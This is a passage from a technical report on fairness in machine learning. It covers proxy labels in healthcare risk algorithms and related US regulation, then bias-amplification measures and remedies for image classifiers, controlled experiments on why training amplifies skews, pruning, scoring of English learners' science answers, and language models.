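This doesn't make all labels equally bad. A defensible label is one whose errors do not lean against any group among the people the model will score and for the decision it will inform. Finding this out takes a second measure of need that does not share the label's faults. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for such a measure:

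- It must not be calculated from the training label, or from the data used to construct that label.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, as opposed to the use of services.
- It must come from outside the data that feed the model.

By these conditions, the blood tests were the best evidence in the Obermeyer study, because they came from hospital records while the algorithm's inputs came from insurance claims. The count of chronic conditions is weaker evidence, because diagnoses were among the model's inputs. The 84% improvement probably also overstates the new label's benefit somewhat, because the label included a measure of health and the company then judged it by counting illnesses.

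*RISED* asks for a correlation of at least 0.70 between the ranking of patients by a model's scores and their ranking by need, where 1 would mean the rankings are identical. If two reasonable measures of need lead to different verdicts on the model, the framework advises obtaining a better measure rather than automatically blocking the model. That seems sensible, but it leaves a hospital without a firm answer when the choice of label matters most.

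Sometimes a better label reveals a problem that the standard one hides. Adebamowo and colleagues describe a model that learned from knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported. Its severity measure accounted for substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than the grades radiologists normally assign.

### What regulators and researchers have done since

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in Science. They told the company to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or else stop using it. Their letter called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", as quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

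Intent has since become more important in federal enforcement. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under the Affordable Care Act that prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* reports that these include tools for predicting risk and allocating resources, which Impact Pro does. Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply, including by making reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that a reorganisation at HHS had made its enforcement plans less clear. A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms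 that the others remain in force.

In July 2026, however, HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Until then, a hospital could break the department's Title VI rules by using criteria with a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose. The department now pursues only intentional discrimination, although it may treat statistical disparities as part of the evidence of intent. A cost label is a typical case of a discriminatory effect without an obvious discriminatory purpose, so Title VI is now unlikely to cover it. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, points out that the change applies only to Title VI. The 2024 rule looks like the more plausible basis for a federal challenge.

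Gulamali and colleagues built a tool called AEquity to help spot bad labels early by comparing candidate labels on a small sample of patients. It trains a network to compress and reconstruct patients' data, and estimates how many examples the network needs for each group. If those numbers differ among the patients a label marks as high-risk, the label may be selecting different kinds of people in each group. The team tested it on 1,024 patients with the same candidate labels as the Obermeyer study. With total cost as the label, the network needed about 1.4 times as many examples for one racial group as for the other. With chronic conditions as the label, there was no significant difference. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which label was better, and a label that selects similar patients from both groups could still be a poor measure of need.

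Adebamowo and colleagues want people to question labels before a model is built. They argue that existing rules on privacy, AI risk and medical devices leave the choice of label "largely outside formal audit scope", though the European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to examine their assumptions about what their data measure. They offer ten questions for journal editors and ethics committees, including whether a proxy works in every population where the model will be used and whether it might reflect access to care. A committee that finds a label inadequate could narrow the study's claims, ask for more documentation or reject the study. Adebamowo and colleagues acknowledge that many committees lack the expertise to make these judgements.

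## Image classifiers that exaggerated gender patterns

Researchers can compare an image classifier's predictions directly with its training data when that data is public. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on two public collections of photographs and counted how often women and men appeared with each activity or object in the training labels and in the predictions. On average, the gender skew was larger in the predictions. They called this bias amplification, and most later work on images starts from their measure.

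### Two collections of photographs

One collection, imSitu, contains photographs of activities. Each photograph is labeled with a verb, such as "cooking", and a short table of who or what plays each part, such as the cook, the food and the tool. Zhao and colleagues dropped verbs that have little to do with people, such as "wagging", which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 photographs.

The other collection, COCO, has labels for 80 kinds of everyday object but none for gender. The team therefore took each person's gender from the pictures' human-written captions, and removed pictures whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman. They kept the 66 objects that appeared often enough with people.

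Men outnumber women for 64.6% of the imSitu verbs and 86.6% of the COCO objects. The heavily male verbs include driving, shooting and coaching, while shopping, microwaving and washing are more often paired with women.

The classifiers predicted all the labels for a picture together. A neural network turned the picture into numbers, which a conditional random field used to score each combination of labels, such as cooking, woman and spatula. The highest-scoring combination became the prediction. Combinations that were common in training tended to score higher, which helps when part of a picture is unclear, since a blurred tool in a cooking scene may well be a spatula. But it also makes the classifiers more likely to label a blurred person in a cooking scene as a woman.

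### From a gap of 33 points to a gap of 68

In the training pictures of cooking, the cook was a woman about 66% of the time and a man about 33%, a gap of 33 percentage points. The model predicted a woman 84% of the time and a man 16%, widening the gap to 68 points. The paper's abstract gives these gaps as 33% and 68%, which are easy to mistake for the share of women.

The study's measure takes the majority gender in the training data and subtracts its share there from its share in the predictions. For cooking, that is 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18.

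On pictures held back from training, amplification averaged 5.0 percentage points across all the imSitu verbs and 7.2 points for verbs where one gender had more than 70% of the training pictures. For the COCO objects, it averaged 3.6 points overall and 8.1 points for the strongly skewed ones.

Cooking is therefore an unusually strong case. Only 45.75% of the verbs showed any amplification. The others added nothing to the average or lowered it, so the average amplification among the amplified verbs must have been about 0.11 or more. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40% in the training pictures to 12% in the predictions, and for "tuning" it rose from 88% to 100%. Amplification was more widespread on COCO, where it affected 65.67% of the objects.

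### Corpus-level constraints

Zhao and colleagues did not try to make the predictions equal for men and women. They tried to keep the share of men for each verb or object within 5 percentage points of its share in the training data. A single prediction can't break or obey such a rule, because it concerns a proportion across many pictures. The team therefore applied the rules, which they called corpus-level constraints, to the whole test set at once:

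1. The program chooses the highest-scoring answer for each picture, as usual.
2. It counts the men and women predicted for each verb and finds the verbs outside the 5-point margin.
3. It adds a penalty to the scores of the over-predicted combinations, such as a woman cooking.
4. It chooses all the answers again with the penalties included, and repeats the process for up to 100 rounds.

The penalty for each constraint changes after every round:

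new penalty = the larger of 0 and (old penalty + 0.1 × the amount by which the predictions exceed the limit)

This technique, Lagrangian relaxation, replaces a strict rule with a penalty for breaking it. The penalty mostly changes the answers for pictures where "man" and "woman" had similar scores. The program never uses the true labels of the test pictures. It relies on the assumption that the test pictures have the same proportions as the training pictures.

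| Test pictures | Amplification before | Amplification after | Reduction | Recognition score before | Recognition score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu | 0.042 | 0.025 | 40.5% | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| COCO | 0.040 | 0.021 | 47.5% | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The constraints barely reduced accuracy, but removed less than half of the amplification. On imSitu, 102 verbs were still outside the margin, down from 149. The predicted share of men among cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, compared with 33% in the training data.

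Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), a different team despite the shared surname, reported less favourable results for the constraints in *Men Also Do Laundry*. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, five times on each collection. The constraints lowered its average precision from 53.4% to 50.7% on COCO and from 67.1% to 54.7% on imSitu. On imSitu the constraints overshot, moving amplification from 0.025 to −0.014. On COCO, amplification averaged −0.006 without the constraints and rose to 0.038 with them. These results suggest that the constraints are an unreliable remedy and that training on COCO does not always amplify its gender skew.

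### A better threshold

Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky found a much simpler remedy. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, they reanalysed the COCO predictions that the 2017 team released. The classifier labelled 75.6% of the pictures "man", but only 71.2% showed men.

A classifier of this kind gives each picture a score for "man" and by default answers "man" whenever the score is above 0.5. Wang and Russakovsky moved this threshold until the classifier predicted men as often as they appeared, a form of calibration. A developer can do this by sorting held-back pictures by score. If 71% of the people in the training data are men and there are 1,000 held-back pictures, the threshold goes just below the 710th highest score.

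Amplification on the test pictures fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The constraints, which require repeated passes over the entire test set, had only reduced it to 0.021.

The surplus of men was small, but it nearly always involved objects that already appeared more often with men. If it had raised the male share of every object by the same 4.4 points, that would have counted as amplification for the 86.6% of objects with a male majority and as a reduction for the rest, for an average amplification of about 0.032. A badly placed threshold alone could therefore account for most of the 0.040.

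So on COCO, the decision rule caused much of the amplification, as it did in the invented cooking example. The amplification still reached users, because they normally receive a classifier's answers and not its scores. But removing it did not require new data or retraining.

### Gender swaying the task, or the task swaying gender

Calibrating the threshold helped because the classifier was making mistakes about gender. Mistakes about objects would have needed a different fix, and the 2017 measure does not distinguish between the two. For example, men made up 70% of the people pictured with a keyboard in the training data, but 83% in the predictions. The classifier could have produced this result by predicting keyboards that weren't there in pictures of men, or by labeling women at keyboards as men.

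Wang and Russakovsky separated these possibilities by using the true labels. Keyboards appeared in 0.32% of the pictures of men, and the classifier predicted them in only 0.20%, so it was not adding keyboards to them. But when a keyboard was present, the classifier predicted a man 78% of the time instead of 70%, so the object was influencing the prediction of gender.

How to correct a bias depends on its direction. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) apply the same distinction to software that writes captions in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* If the software adds knives to pictures of women, they recommend training it on more pictures of women with other objects. If it writes "woman" whenever there is a knife, it needs more pictures of men with knives.

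Reducing one kind of error can increase another. Equalizer, a captioning model designed to choose gendered words more accurately, often wrote "woman" where an earlier model had wrongly written "man". But some of those captions contained new mistakes about what the woman was doing or holding.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that many applications should not predict gender. Captioning software that writes "person" cannot choose between "man" and "woman" based on a keyboard in the image. As with hiring tools, developers would still need gender labels for testing.

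### The two formulas

In the formulas below, *g* is a gender and *T* is a task, which can be an activity or an object. *P* means a proportion, the vertical bar means "among", and a hat marks a prediction. For each task, the 2017 measure takes the gender with more than half of the training examples and calculates

Δ = P(ĝ | T̂) − P(g | T)

This is that gender's share of the pictures predicted to show the task, minus its share of the training pictures that do show it. The final score is the average of Δ over all tasks.

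The directional measure has a separate formula for each direction:

- **Gender swaying the task:** Δ = P(T̂ | g) − P(T | g). This is how often the model predicts the task for people of that gender, minus how often they perform it.
- **The task swaying gender:** Δ = P(ĝ | T) − P(g | T). This is how often the model predicts that gender when the task is present, minus how often it is correct.

The directional measure covers every combination of gender and task, including those that are rare in the data. If a gender and a task occur together more often than by chance, meaning P(g and T) > P(g) × P(T), Δ keeps its sign. Otherwise, the measure reverses the sign, because making a rare combination even rarer also strengthens the pattern. The final score is the average over all combinations.

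Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with 40 women, 30 of whom are painting, and 40 men, 10 of whom are painting. Suppose a model predicts that 36 of the women and 4 of the men are painting, and gets everyone's gender right.

| | Painting in the data | Painting in the predictions | Δ | After adjusting the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 of 40 (0.75) | 36 of 40 (0.90) | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Men | 10 of 40 (0.25) | 4 of 40 (0.10) | −0.15 | +0.15 |

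Women who paint make up 30 of the 80 people, or 0.375. This is above the 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 expected by chance, so the sign for women stays the same. Men who paint make up only 0.125, so their sign is reversed. The average is 0.15. The 2017 measure also gives 0.15, because women are 30 of the 40 actual painters (0.75) and 36 of the 40 predicted painters (0.90).

Accuracy would not reveal this pattern. Another model might predict that 24 women and 16 men are painting. If each model makes as few mistakes as its totals allow, both are wrong about six women and six men, which makes them both 85% accurate. But the second model scores −0.15 because it weakens the link between women and painting.

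### How the older measure can return the wrong sign

The two measures agree on the painters because the data contain equal numbers of women and men. Wang and Russakovsky constructed another example with two unnamed groups of 90 and 30 people. In the table, these groups are men and women, and the task is again painting.

| | Men painting | Women painting | Men's share of all painters |
|---|---|---|---|
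| Training data | 30 of 90 | 20 of 30 | 60% |
| Predictions | 0 of 90 | 30 of 30 | 0% |

Women in the data are twice as likely as men to be painting. The model exaggerates this as far as possible by predicting that every woman and no man is painting. But men are 60% of the painters in the data, because it contains many more men than women, so the 2017 measure treats painting as a male activity. It subtracts this share from men's share of the predicted painters, and the result, 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, would mean that the model had greatly reduced the bias.

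The directional measure gives the correct sign. For men, Δ is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, and the measure flips this to +1/3 because men and painting occur together less often than they would by chance. For women, Δ is 1 − 2/3 = +1/3. The average is about +0.33.

Something similar happened with ovens in COCO, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men made up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the 2017 measure counted ovens as male. But 56% is low for a collection with so many men, which means ovens are associated with women. The classifier strengthened that association by lowering the men's share by 10 points, and the measure recorded this as −0.10, a reduction in bias. The link between keyboards and men is doubtful for the same reason, since their 70% share of men is about what COCO would produce for an object unrelated to gender.

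Wang and Russakovsky also tested whether their measure responds properly when the direction of the bias changes. They trained networks on COCO pictures with the people covered by masks. Hiding a person's gender should reduce its influence on the predicted objects and force the network to guess gender from the objects. As expected, with full masks, the score for gender's influence on object predictions fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051, and the score for objects' influence on gender predictions rose from 0.0267 to 0.0491. The 2017 measure rose from 0.0101 to 0.0193 and did not show that one kind of bias had decreased.

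### What a score of zero can hide

Zero amplification means only that the model kept the pattern in its data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, which uses the directional measure, warns that the model's predictions may still be biased.

This makes the measure a poor test of fairness for predictions about crime. On data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification at nearly any threshold. Yet the tool wrongly classified people as high-risk much more often in one racial group than in the other. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* suggests that COMPAS itself probably enlarges the racial disparity in its data. The near-zero score counts against this, although the two papers measure disparity differently.

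Some tasks have no correct answer to use as a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model called FitBERT fill in pronouns in sentences about people's occupations, then compared the same output with three baselines. The amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137 when they assumed that each occupation should be equally split between "he" and "she", 0.037 when they used Wikipedia (part of the model's training data), and −0.125 when they used American employment statistics.

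Even with good labels, the training data may be an unsuitable baseline if the test pictures have a different gender ratio. Suppose women are 66% of the cooks in training and 75% in the test set. A model that labels every test picture correctly would appear to amplify the skew by 9 points on the 2017 measure. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, propose comparing the predictions with the true labels of the same test pictures. This isolates the model's errors, but it no longer compares the predictions with the training data.

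A dataset can also contain patterns that its labels do not record. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, imagine a collection with equal numbers of men and women cooking, where most women wear hairnets and most men do not. A model could learn to predict "woman" from the hairnet. If nobody has labelled the hairnets, both the 2017 measure and the directional one give zero, because cooking and gender are balanced.

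Tokas and colleagues found a real case of this in a part of COCO that they had balanced by gender for 12 objects. As they covered more of each person, the network relied increasingly on the surroundings to guess gender, including unlabelled skis and ski poles, but both measures stayed at zero. Their alternative trains a second model to predict gender from the task, or the task from gender, and compares how well that model does with the true labels and with the predicted ones. It detected the growing reliance on the surroundings. But if a company hires 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female ones, the alternative treats the data as biased because the numbers are unequal, even though the hiring rate is the same. The directional measure treats the data as unbiased, and Tokas and colleagues accept that it is the better choice there.

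Some gender patterns also appear only when labels are combined. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each lean towards men, but pictures of people unloading things indoors lean towards women, who are often unloading laundry or dishes. *Men Also Do Laundry* balanced COCO by gender for each object separately and measured how far the predicted gender shares then moved from the training shares. The average change was 5.5 percentage points for single objects and 21.9 points once combinations were included. Some of this may be noise, since Dwivedi and colleagues point out that rare combinations have unstable scores but count as much as common ones.

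Averages can also hide changes, because increases and decreases cancel out. On a balanced version of imSitu, the average score for the task's influence on predicted gender was 0.007, but it was 0.119 when the team counted every change as positive. The score of 0.001 after threshold tuning on COCO could therefore hide larger changes for individual objects.

The choice of measure can reverse a network's ranking. When Tokas and colleagues tested nine networks on imSitu, a small network called SqueezeNet amplified bias the least on the directional measure of gender's influence on the task, but the most on the 2017 measure. VGG16, an older and larger network, amplified bias the most on the directional measure and the second least on the 2017 measure.

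These results provide little evidence about current systems that describe pictures in ordinary language. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six of them. When the models wrote captions for COCO pictures, their error rates for men and women differed by less than 2 percentage points, although a caption that avoided gendered words counted as correct. The models did much worse when they had to choose "his" or "her" in phrases such as "the doctor and his/her stethoscope". One model's error rate was 28 points higher for pictures of women, and another's was 13 points higher for pictures of men. These differences in error rates do not show whether the models amplified anything in their training data.

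### Variation between training runs

Training usually begins from random settings, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of network five times each to judge whether celebrities in photographs looked young or had big noses. One type was consistently the most precise, but amplification varied so much between runs that the ranges for the three types overlapped, and the researchers could not tell which type amplified most. Changing how skewed the training data were clearly affected amplification.

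They therefore recommend reporting a range over several runs. Of the 48 fairness papers they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, 25 reported at least one fairness result without a range. The 2017 study also gave single figures, so readers cannot tell how much its 0.042 for imSitu would have changed if the team had trained the same classifier again.

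## Controlled experiments on why training amplifies a skew

Tests on real photographs can show that a classifier amplified a skew, but they rarely show why. Pictures of cooking differ in thousands of ways, so nobody can retrain a classifier on imSitu with only the link between women and cooking weakened. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Melissa Hall and four colleagues at Meta instead created artificial groups and set the skew themselves. They found that amplification occurs mainly when a picture's group is easier to recognise than its correct label.

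### Making groups by inverting colours

The team used three standard collections of small pictures: Fashion MNIST, which shows clothing, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show 10 and 100 kinds of animals and objects. The basic experiment had five steps:

1. They divided the kinds of object into two halves at random and gave one half the label A and the other half the label B. The network's task was to predict the label.
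2. They inverted the colours of some pictures, so that light became dark. Inverted pictures formed one group and normal pictures the other.
3. They inverted a share ½ − ε of the A pictures and a share ½ + ε of the B pictures, where ε is a number they chose between 0 and ½. The skew is the difference between the two shares, 2ε.
4. They trained a network and compared its predictions with the true labels of test pictures that had the same skew. They used the directional measure, in the direction from group to label.
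5. They repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the objects, so that the result did not depend on one lucky split.

Suppose ε is 0.3 and there are 500 pictures with each label. The team would invert 20% of the A pictures (100) and 80% of the B pictures (400). A network that ignored the objects and labeled every inverted picture B and every normal one A would be right 80% of the time. But it would label all the inverted pictures B when only 80% of them are, an amplification of 0.20, which is the highest possible at this skew.

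Inverted colours make a good artificial group because they have nothing to do with what a picture shows, so any influence they have on the predictions must come from the skew. They are also easy to detect. A network the team trained only to spot them was right for every test picture in Fashion MNIST and 96% of those in CIFAR-100.

### How amplification changed with the skew

With no skew, there was no amplification. At intermediate levels, the networks consistently amplified the skew, and amplification increased with the skew until the skew was nearly total. With a total skew, every inverted picture in Fashion MNIST already had the label B, so the skew could not increase and amplification was zero. On CIFAR-100, amplification fell below zero, probably because the networks sometimes failed to detect that a picture was inverted.

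Hall and colleagues also varied the size of the CIFAR-100 networks, from 8 to 110 layers and from 4 to 64 channels in the first layer. Amplification was lowest at intermediate sizes and rose as networks became smaller or larger. They think a small network probably relies on the colours because it cannot learn to recognise a hundred kinds of object well. A large network can learn both the objects and the colours, and using both makes its answers more confident, which lowers its training error.

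Weight decay, a penalty that keeps the numbers in a network small, had the same V-shaped effect. Amplification was lowest with a penalty of 0.00052, while accuracy was highest with 0.00019. A developer may therefore have to give up some accuracy to reduce amplification.

The team also varied the amount of training data, from 10% to 100% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, and found less amplification at both extremes than in between. Networks trained on plenty of data modelled the objects better, while those trained on very little probably memorised individual pictures and never learned the skew well enough to exaggerate it.

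### When the group is easier to recognise than the label

Amplification was much stronger early in training. At ε = 0.3, the networks quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern, such as inverted B pictures. They were very inaccurate at first on the exceptions, such as inverted A pictures, and improved only gradually. Using the colours was the fastest way to reduce the average error. After that, the networks could improve further only by learning about the objects. Amplification then declined, apart from a slight rise near the end.

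To test this explanation, Hall and colleagues swapped the tasks. The networks now had to predict whether a picture was inverted, and the kind of object determined the group. This time the networks weakened the skew early in training, because the label was easier to learn than the group.

In another test, the researchers blended two CIFAR-10 pictures, one that determined the label and one that determined the group. When the label picture was more visible, the networks weakened the skew. As the group picture became more visible, the networks weakened the skew less and eventually amplified it.

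Developers usually cannot choose whether the group or the label is easier to recognise. In hiring, for example, a candidate's gender may be easier to infer from a résumé than how well that person would do the job. Checking this could mean building a model to predict gender, which many developers would rather avoid. Hall and colleagues suggest choosing a network's size, weight decay and training time partly by how much they amplify a skew, but measuring that amplification also requires group labels. Their experiments covered only images, two labels and two groups, so the best settings for another task could be quite different.

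### Many weak clues that point the same way

A classifier can also over-predict one label when the labels are equally common. Leino and colleagues proved that some over-prediction makes a classifier more accurate, but they also found a kind that does not. They measured over-prediction against the true share of each label, and their analysis does not involve groups.

Researchers generated data with two strong clues, one for each label, and up to several hundred weak clues that all pointed to the same label. With unlimited data, logistic regression, a standard method, would give each weak clue a suitably small weight and predict both labels equally often. With 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, it gave the weak clues too much weight. The error from a single clue hardly matters, but the errors from hundreds of clues pointing to the same label add up, so the model predicted that label too often. The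 effect shrank as the training set grew.

The analysis assumes that the clues follow normal distributions and are independent of each other once the label is known. Real data seldom meet these conditions exactly, but Leino and colleagues found the same problem in deep networks, whose final layer also combines many weighted clues. Their remedy is to find and delete the weak clues that are overweighted. In a network that predicted whether people had labelled a celebrity's photograph "attractive", this removed 95% of the bias without reducing accuracy.

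### Why training stalls near the majority's solution

Bachoc and colleagues explain mathematically why a model can take so long to learn about a minority. They prove that the best model for everyone lies close to a model that fits only the majority:

distance between the two models ≤ 4 × (largest pull from the minority) ÷ (smallest curvature of the majority's error)

The "pull" is how strongly the minority's part of the average error responds to changes in the model's parameters. The "curvature" is how sharply the majority's part bends around the points where its slope is zero. The proof assumes that the error is smooth, that it bends in every direction at those points, and that the pull is small compared with the curvature.

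Suppose a model has a single adjustable number. The majority's errors are smallest when the number is 0 and the minority's when it is 100, but the minority counts for only a hundredth as much. The best compromise is 100 × 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99. If training starts at −200 and moves by a hundredth of the slope at each step, it takes about 525 steps to reach 0. It then takes another 230 or so to cover nine-tenths of the remaining distance to the compromise, which is less than 1, because the error curve is almost flat there.

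In a real network, such a small distance can determine whether the model recognises the minority at all. Bachoc and colleagues kept only 50 of the 5,000 training pictures for one kind of object in CIFAR-10 and all the pictures for the other nine. They counted how many passes through the data each network needed to reach 90% accuracy overall, and how many more it needed to reach 90% on the rare kind. The smallest network needed 450% more passes for the rare kind, and the largest needed 145% more. When the rare kind kept 80% of its pictures, there was no delay. In census data where high-income women made up 3% of the examples, the delay was 416%.

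Larger networks reduced the delay here, but the largest networks in the colour experiments amplified the skew more than medium-sized ones did. These findings are compatible because Bachoc and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on the training pictures, and a network can fit rare training pictures while still relying on the group to judge new ones. They recommend larger networks and longer training, but warn that very large networks can pick up misleading patterns.

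### One model for two groups

Unequal group sizes are not the only cause of unequal errors. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analysed a model simple enough for them to calculate its expected errors from a formula. They compared one model trained on both groups with two models trained separately:

amplification ratio = (gap in error between the groups with one shared model) ÷ (gap in error with two separate models)

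They call it amplification when this ratio is above 1. Their baseline is therefore a pair of separate models, and the ratio cannot be compared with the scores from the colour experiments.

The analysis assumes that each group's data follow a normal distribution and that the model is linear. The adjustable width of a random transformation stands in for the size of a neural network. The formulas hold when the numbers of examples, features and parameters are all large.

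The ratio could exceed 1 even when the groups were equally large. It was especially high when the model had more parameters than examples and the number of features was close to the number of examples. In that situation, collecting data until both groups are the same size would not be enough. Subramonian and colleagues also studied data with extra features that varied only in the minority group, and in some cases the minority's error stayed higher however large the model became.

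Sharing a model can also help the group with worse data. In another test, the team coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates. A single network trained on both had similar error rates for the two, because it also learned to read green digits from the more reliable red labels.

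The ratio was close to 1 early in training and usually rose afterwards in models with more parameters than examples. In the colour experiments, Hall and colleagues instead found the most amplification early on. Stopping training early could therefore reduce amplification on one measure and increase it on the other. Subramonian and colleagues add that some causes of amplification may be different in real neural networks, which are not linear.

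### What happens when developers shrink a network

Developers often compress a trained network so that it runs on a phone, for instance by deleting most of its numbers, which is called pruning. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, studied networks that judge whether celebrities in photographs have blond hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures, compared with 14% for blond women. (The dataset records only whether someone is male, so "women" here means everyone else.)

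Removing 95% of the numbers lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The table gives the error rates before and after pruning, with the latter calculated from the published percentage increases.

| Error | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond hair missed | 62.65% | 67.9% | 19.09% | 26.8% |

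Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies existing bias. They emphasise the first row, where the error rate rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. But the men's rate started very low and rose by less than half a percentage point. In the second row, the rate rose more for women.

Their baseline is the network before compression. Compared with the true labels, the skew seems to have shrunk slightly. The published error rates imply that women were labelled blond about 18 percentage points more often than men, that the original networks predicted about the same gap, and that the pruned ones predicted a gap of about 16 points. So the study shows that pruning can do uneven damage while barely changing accuracy, but not that it strengthened the link between gender and hair colour.

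The study also produced a useful check for developers who have no group labels. The pictures on which the original and compressed networks disagreed were unusually difficult, and the original networks got only about half of them right. These pictures also included a disproportionate number of people with rare attributes, so they are a good place for an auditor to start.

Later work suggests that pruning has to be severe to increase bias much. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) tested networks with 80% to 99.5% of their weights removed. It reports a notable increase in bias against protected groups only when about 95% or more of the weights were removed, and only for some attributes.

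### Scoring English learners' science answers

*BRIDGE the Gap* tests for amplification in a real task, the scoring of short written answers from the California Science Test. Human raters gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Pupils who were still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and on a typical question fewer than 4% of their answers earned the top score.

The team chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each, to have enough high-scoring learners for a reliable test. They then trained a small language model, BERT, on only 1% of the training answers, or about 1,400 per question, to simulate questions with far fewer responses. On all five, the gap in top scores between learners and other pupils was wider in the model's scores than in the human ones, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the human gap.

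This increase can be split into false high scores and false low scores, each counted as a share of all the answers from that group:

amplification = (false high scores for other pupils − false high scores for learners) + (false low scores for learners − false low scores for other pupils)

For example, suppose there are 100 answers from each group. Among the other pupils, 30 answers deserve the top score, and the model wrongly raises 4 answers and wrongly lowers 3, so 31 get it. Among the learners, 10 answers deserve it, and the model wrongly raises 1 and wrongly lowers 2, so 9 get it. The gap grows from 20 to 22 points, and the formula gives the same 2-point increase, (4 − 1) + (2 − 3) = 2.

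In this invented case, a learner who deserves the top score is twice as likely as another pupil to lose it (2 in 10 compared with 3 in 30). Yet the second bracket is negative because so few learners deserve the top score. The amplification score can therefore understate the unfairness to the strongest learners. The team expected both brackets to be positive, but they report only the total in their results table.

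Their remedy is to generate more of the kind of answers the data lack. A larger language model, GPT-4o, rewrites the scientific content of another pupil's high-scoring answer in the style of an English learner. A second model discards rewrites that do not look like real pupils' work. The team added 20 of these answers per question to the training data and compared the results with those from adding up to 20 real answers by high-scoring English learners.

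| Amplification, in percentage points | No added answers | Real answers added | Synthetic answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| Question 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Question 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Question 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Question 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 0.50 |

The synthetic answers clearly helped on questions 1 and 5, but the improvement on question 3 could be chance. Accuracy hardly changed on any question. On question 4, neither kind of answer helped, and duplicating the existing high-scoring learners' answers made amplification worse, at 2.00 points.

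It is less clear that this task meets the main condition from the colour experiments, that the group is easier to recognise than the score. A simple classifier achieved about 0.8 at distinguishing learners' answers from other pupils' answers with the same score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scoring model gave the right score about 90% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but they do not suggest that the condition was met. The shortage of high-scoring learners in the training data seems a more likely cause. Training the same model on all the available answers would be a good way to test this.

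### How far the findings carry over to large models

Most of these experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards and choose between a few labels. Large language models write free text, and their training data are so vast that even measuring the skew is hard.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest equivalent to the colour experiments in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They trained language models on pairs of artificial statements. The two statements in a pair were mostly identical but differed in one part and in their endings, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". One statement in each pair appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. They then measured how often a model gave the common ending when the prompt called for the rare one.

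This error became more frequent as the imbalance grew, and each tenfold increase in the imbalance raised the error rate by about the same amount. Every statement in the training data was correct, so the models themselves had exaggerated the common pattern at the expense of the rare one. Zhang and colleagues tested models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters and found more of these errors in the larger ones, whereas Bachoc and colleagues measured shorter delays in larger image networks. But the language models trained on fewer than 20 million words and word fragments, far fewer than models of that size normally get, so the effect of size may not hold in ordinary training.

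The compression results do not fully hold for language models. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. On the main set of questions, the models lost a larger proportion of their accuracy on well-known facts than on obscure ones, although they still answered questions about well-known facts best. If compression mainly damaged whatever was rare in the training data, accuracy on obscure facts should have fallen most.

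Wu and colleagues compared compressed models with the uncompressed versions and found that averages hid uneven changes, as in the study of blond hair. One compression method made a model about 6 percentage points more likely to choose the stereotyped answer in examples about men and about 4 points less likely in those about women, but the overall figure barely moved.

Studies of language models trained on ordinary text are more realistic but have weaker baselines. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 versions of models saved at different points in training. It tested whether a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, than to a version with the opposite meaning. In one model, this preference rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of initial training and then stayed fairly stable.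 Hall and colleagues' networks also learned the skew quickly, but later relied on it less.

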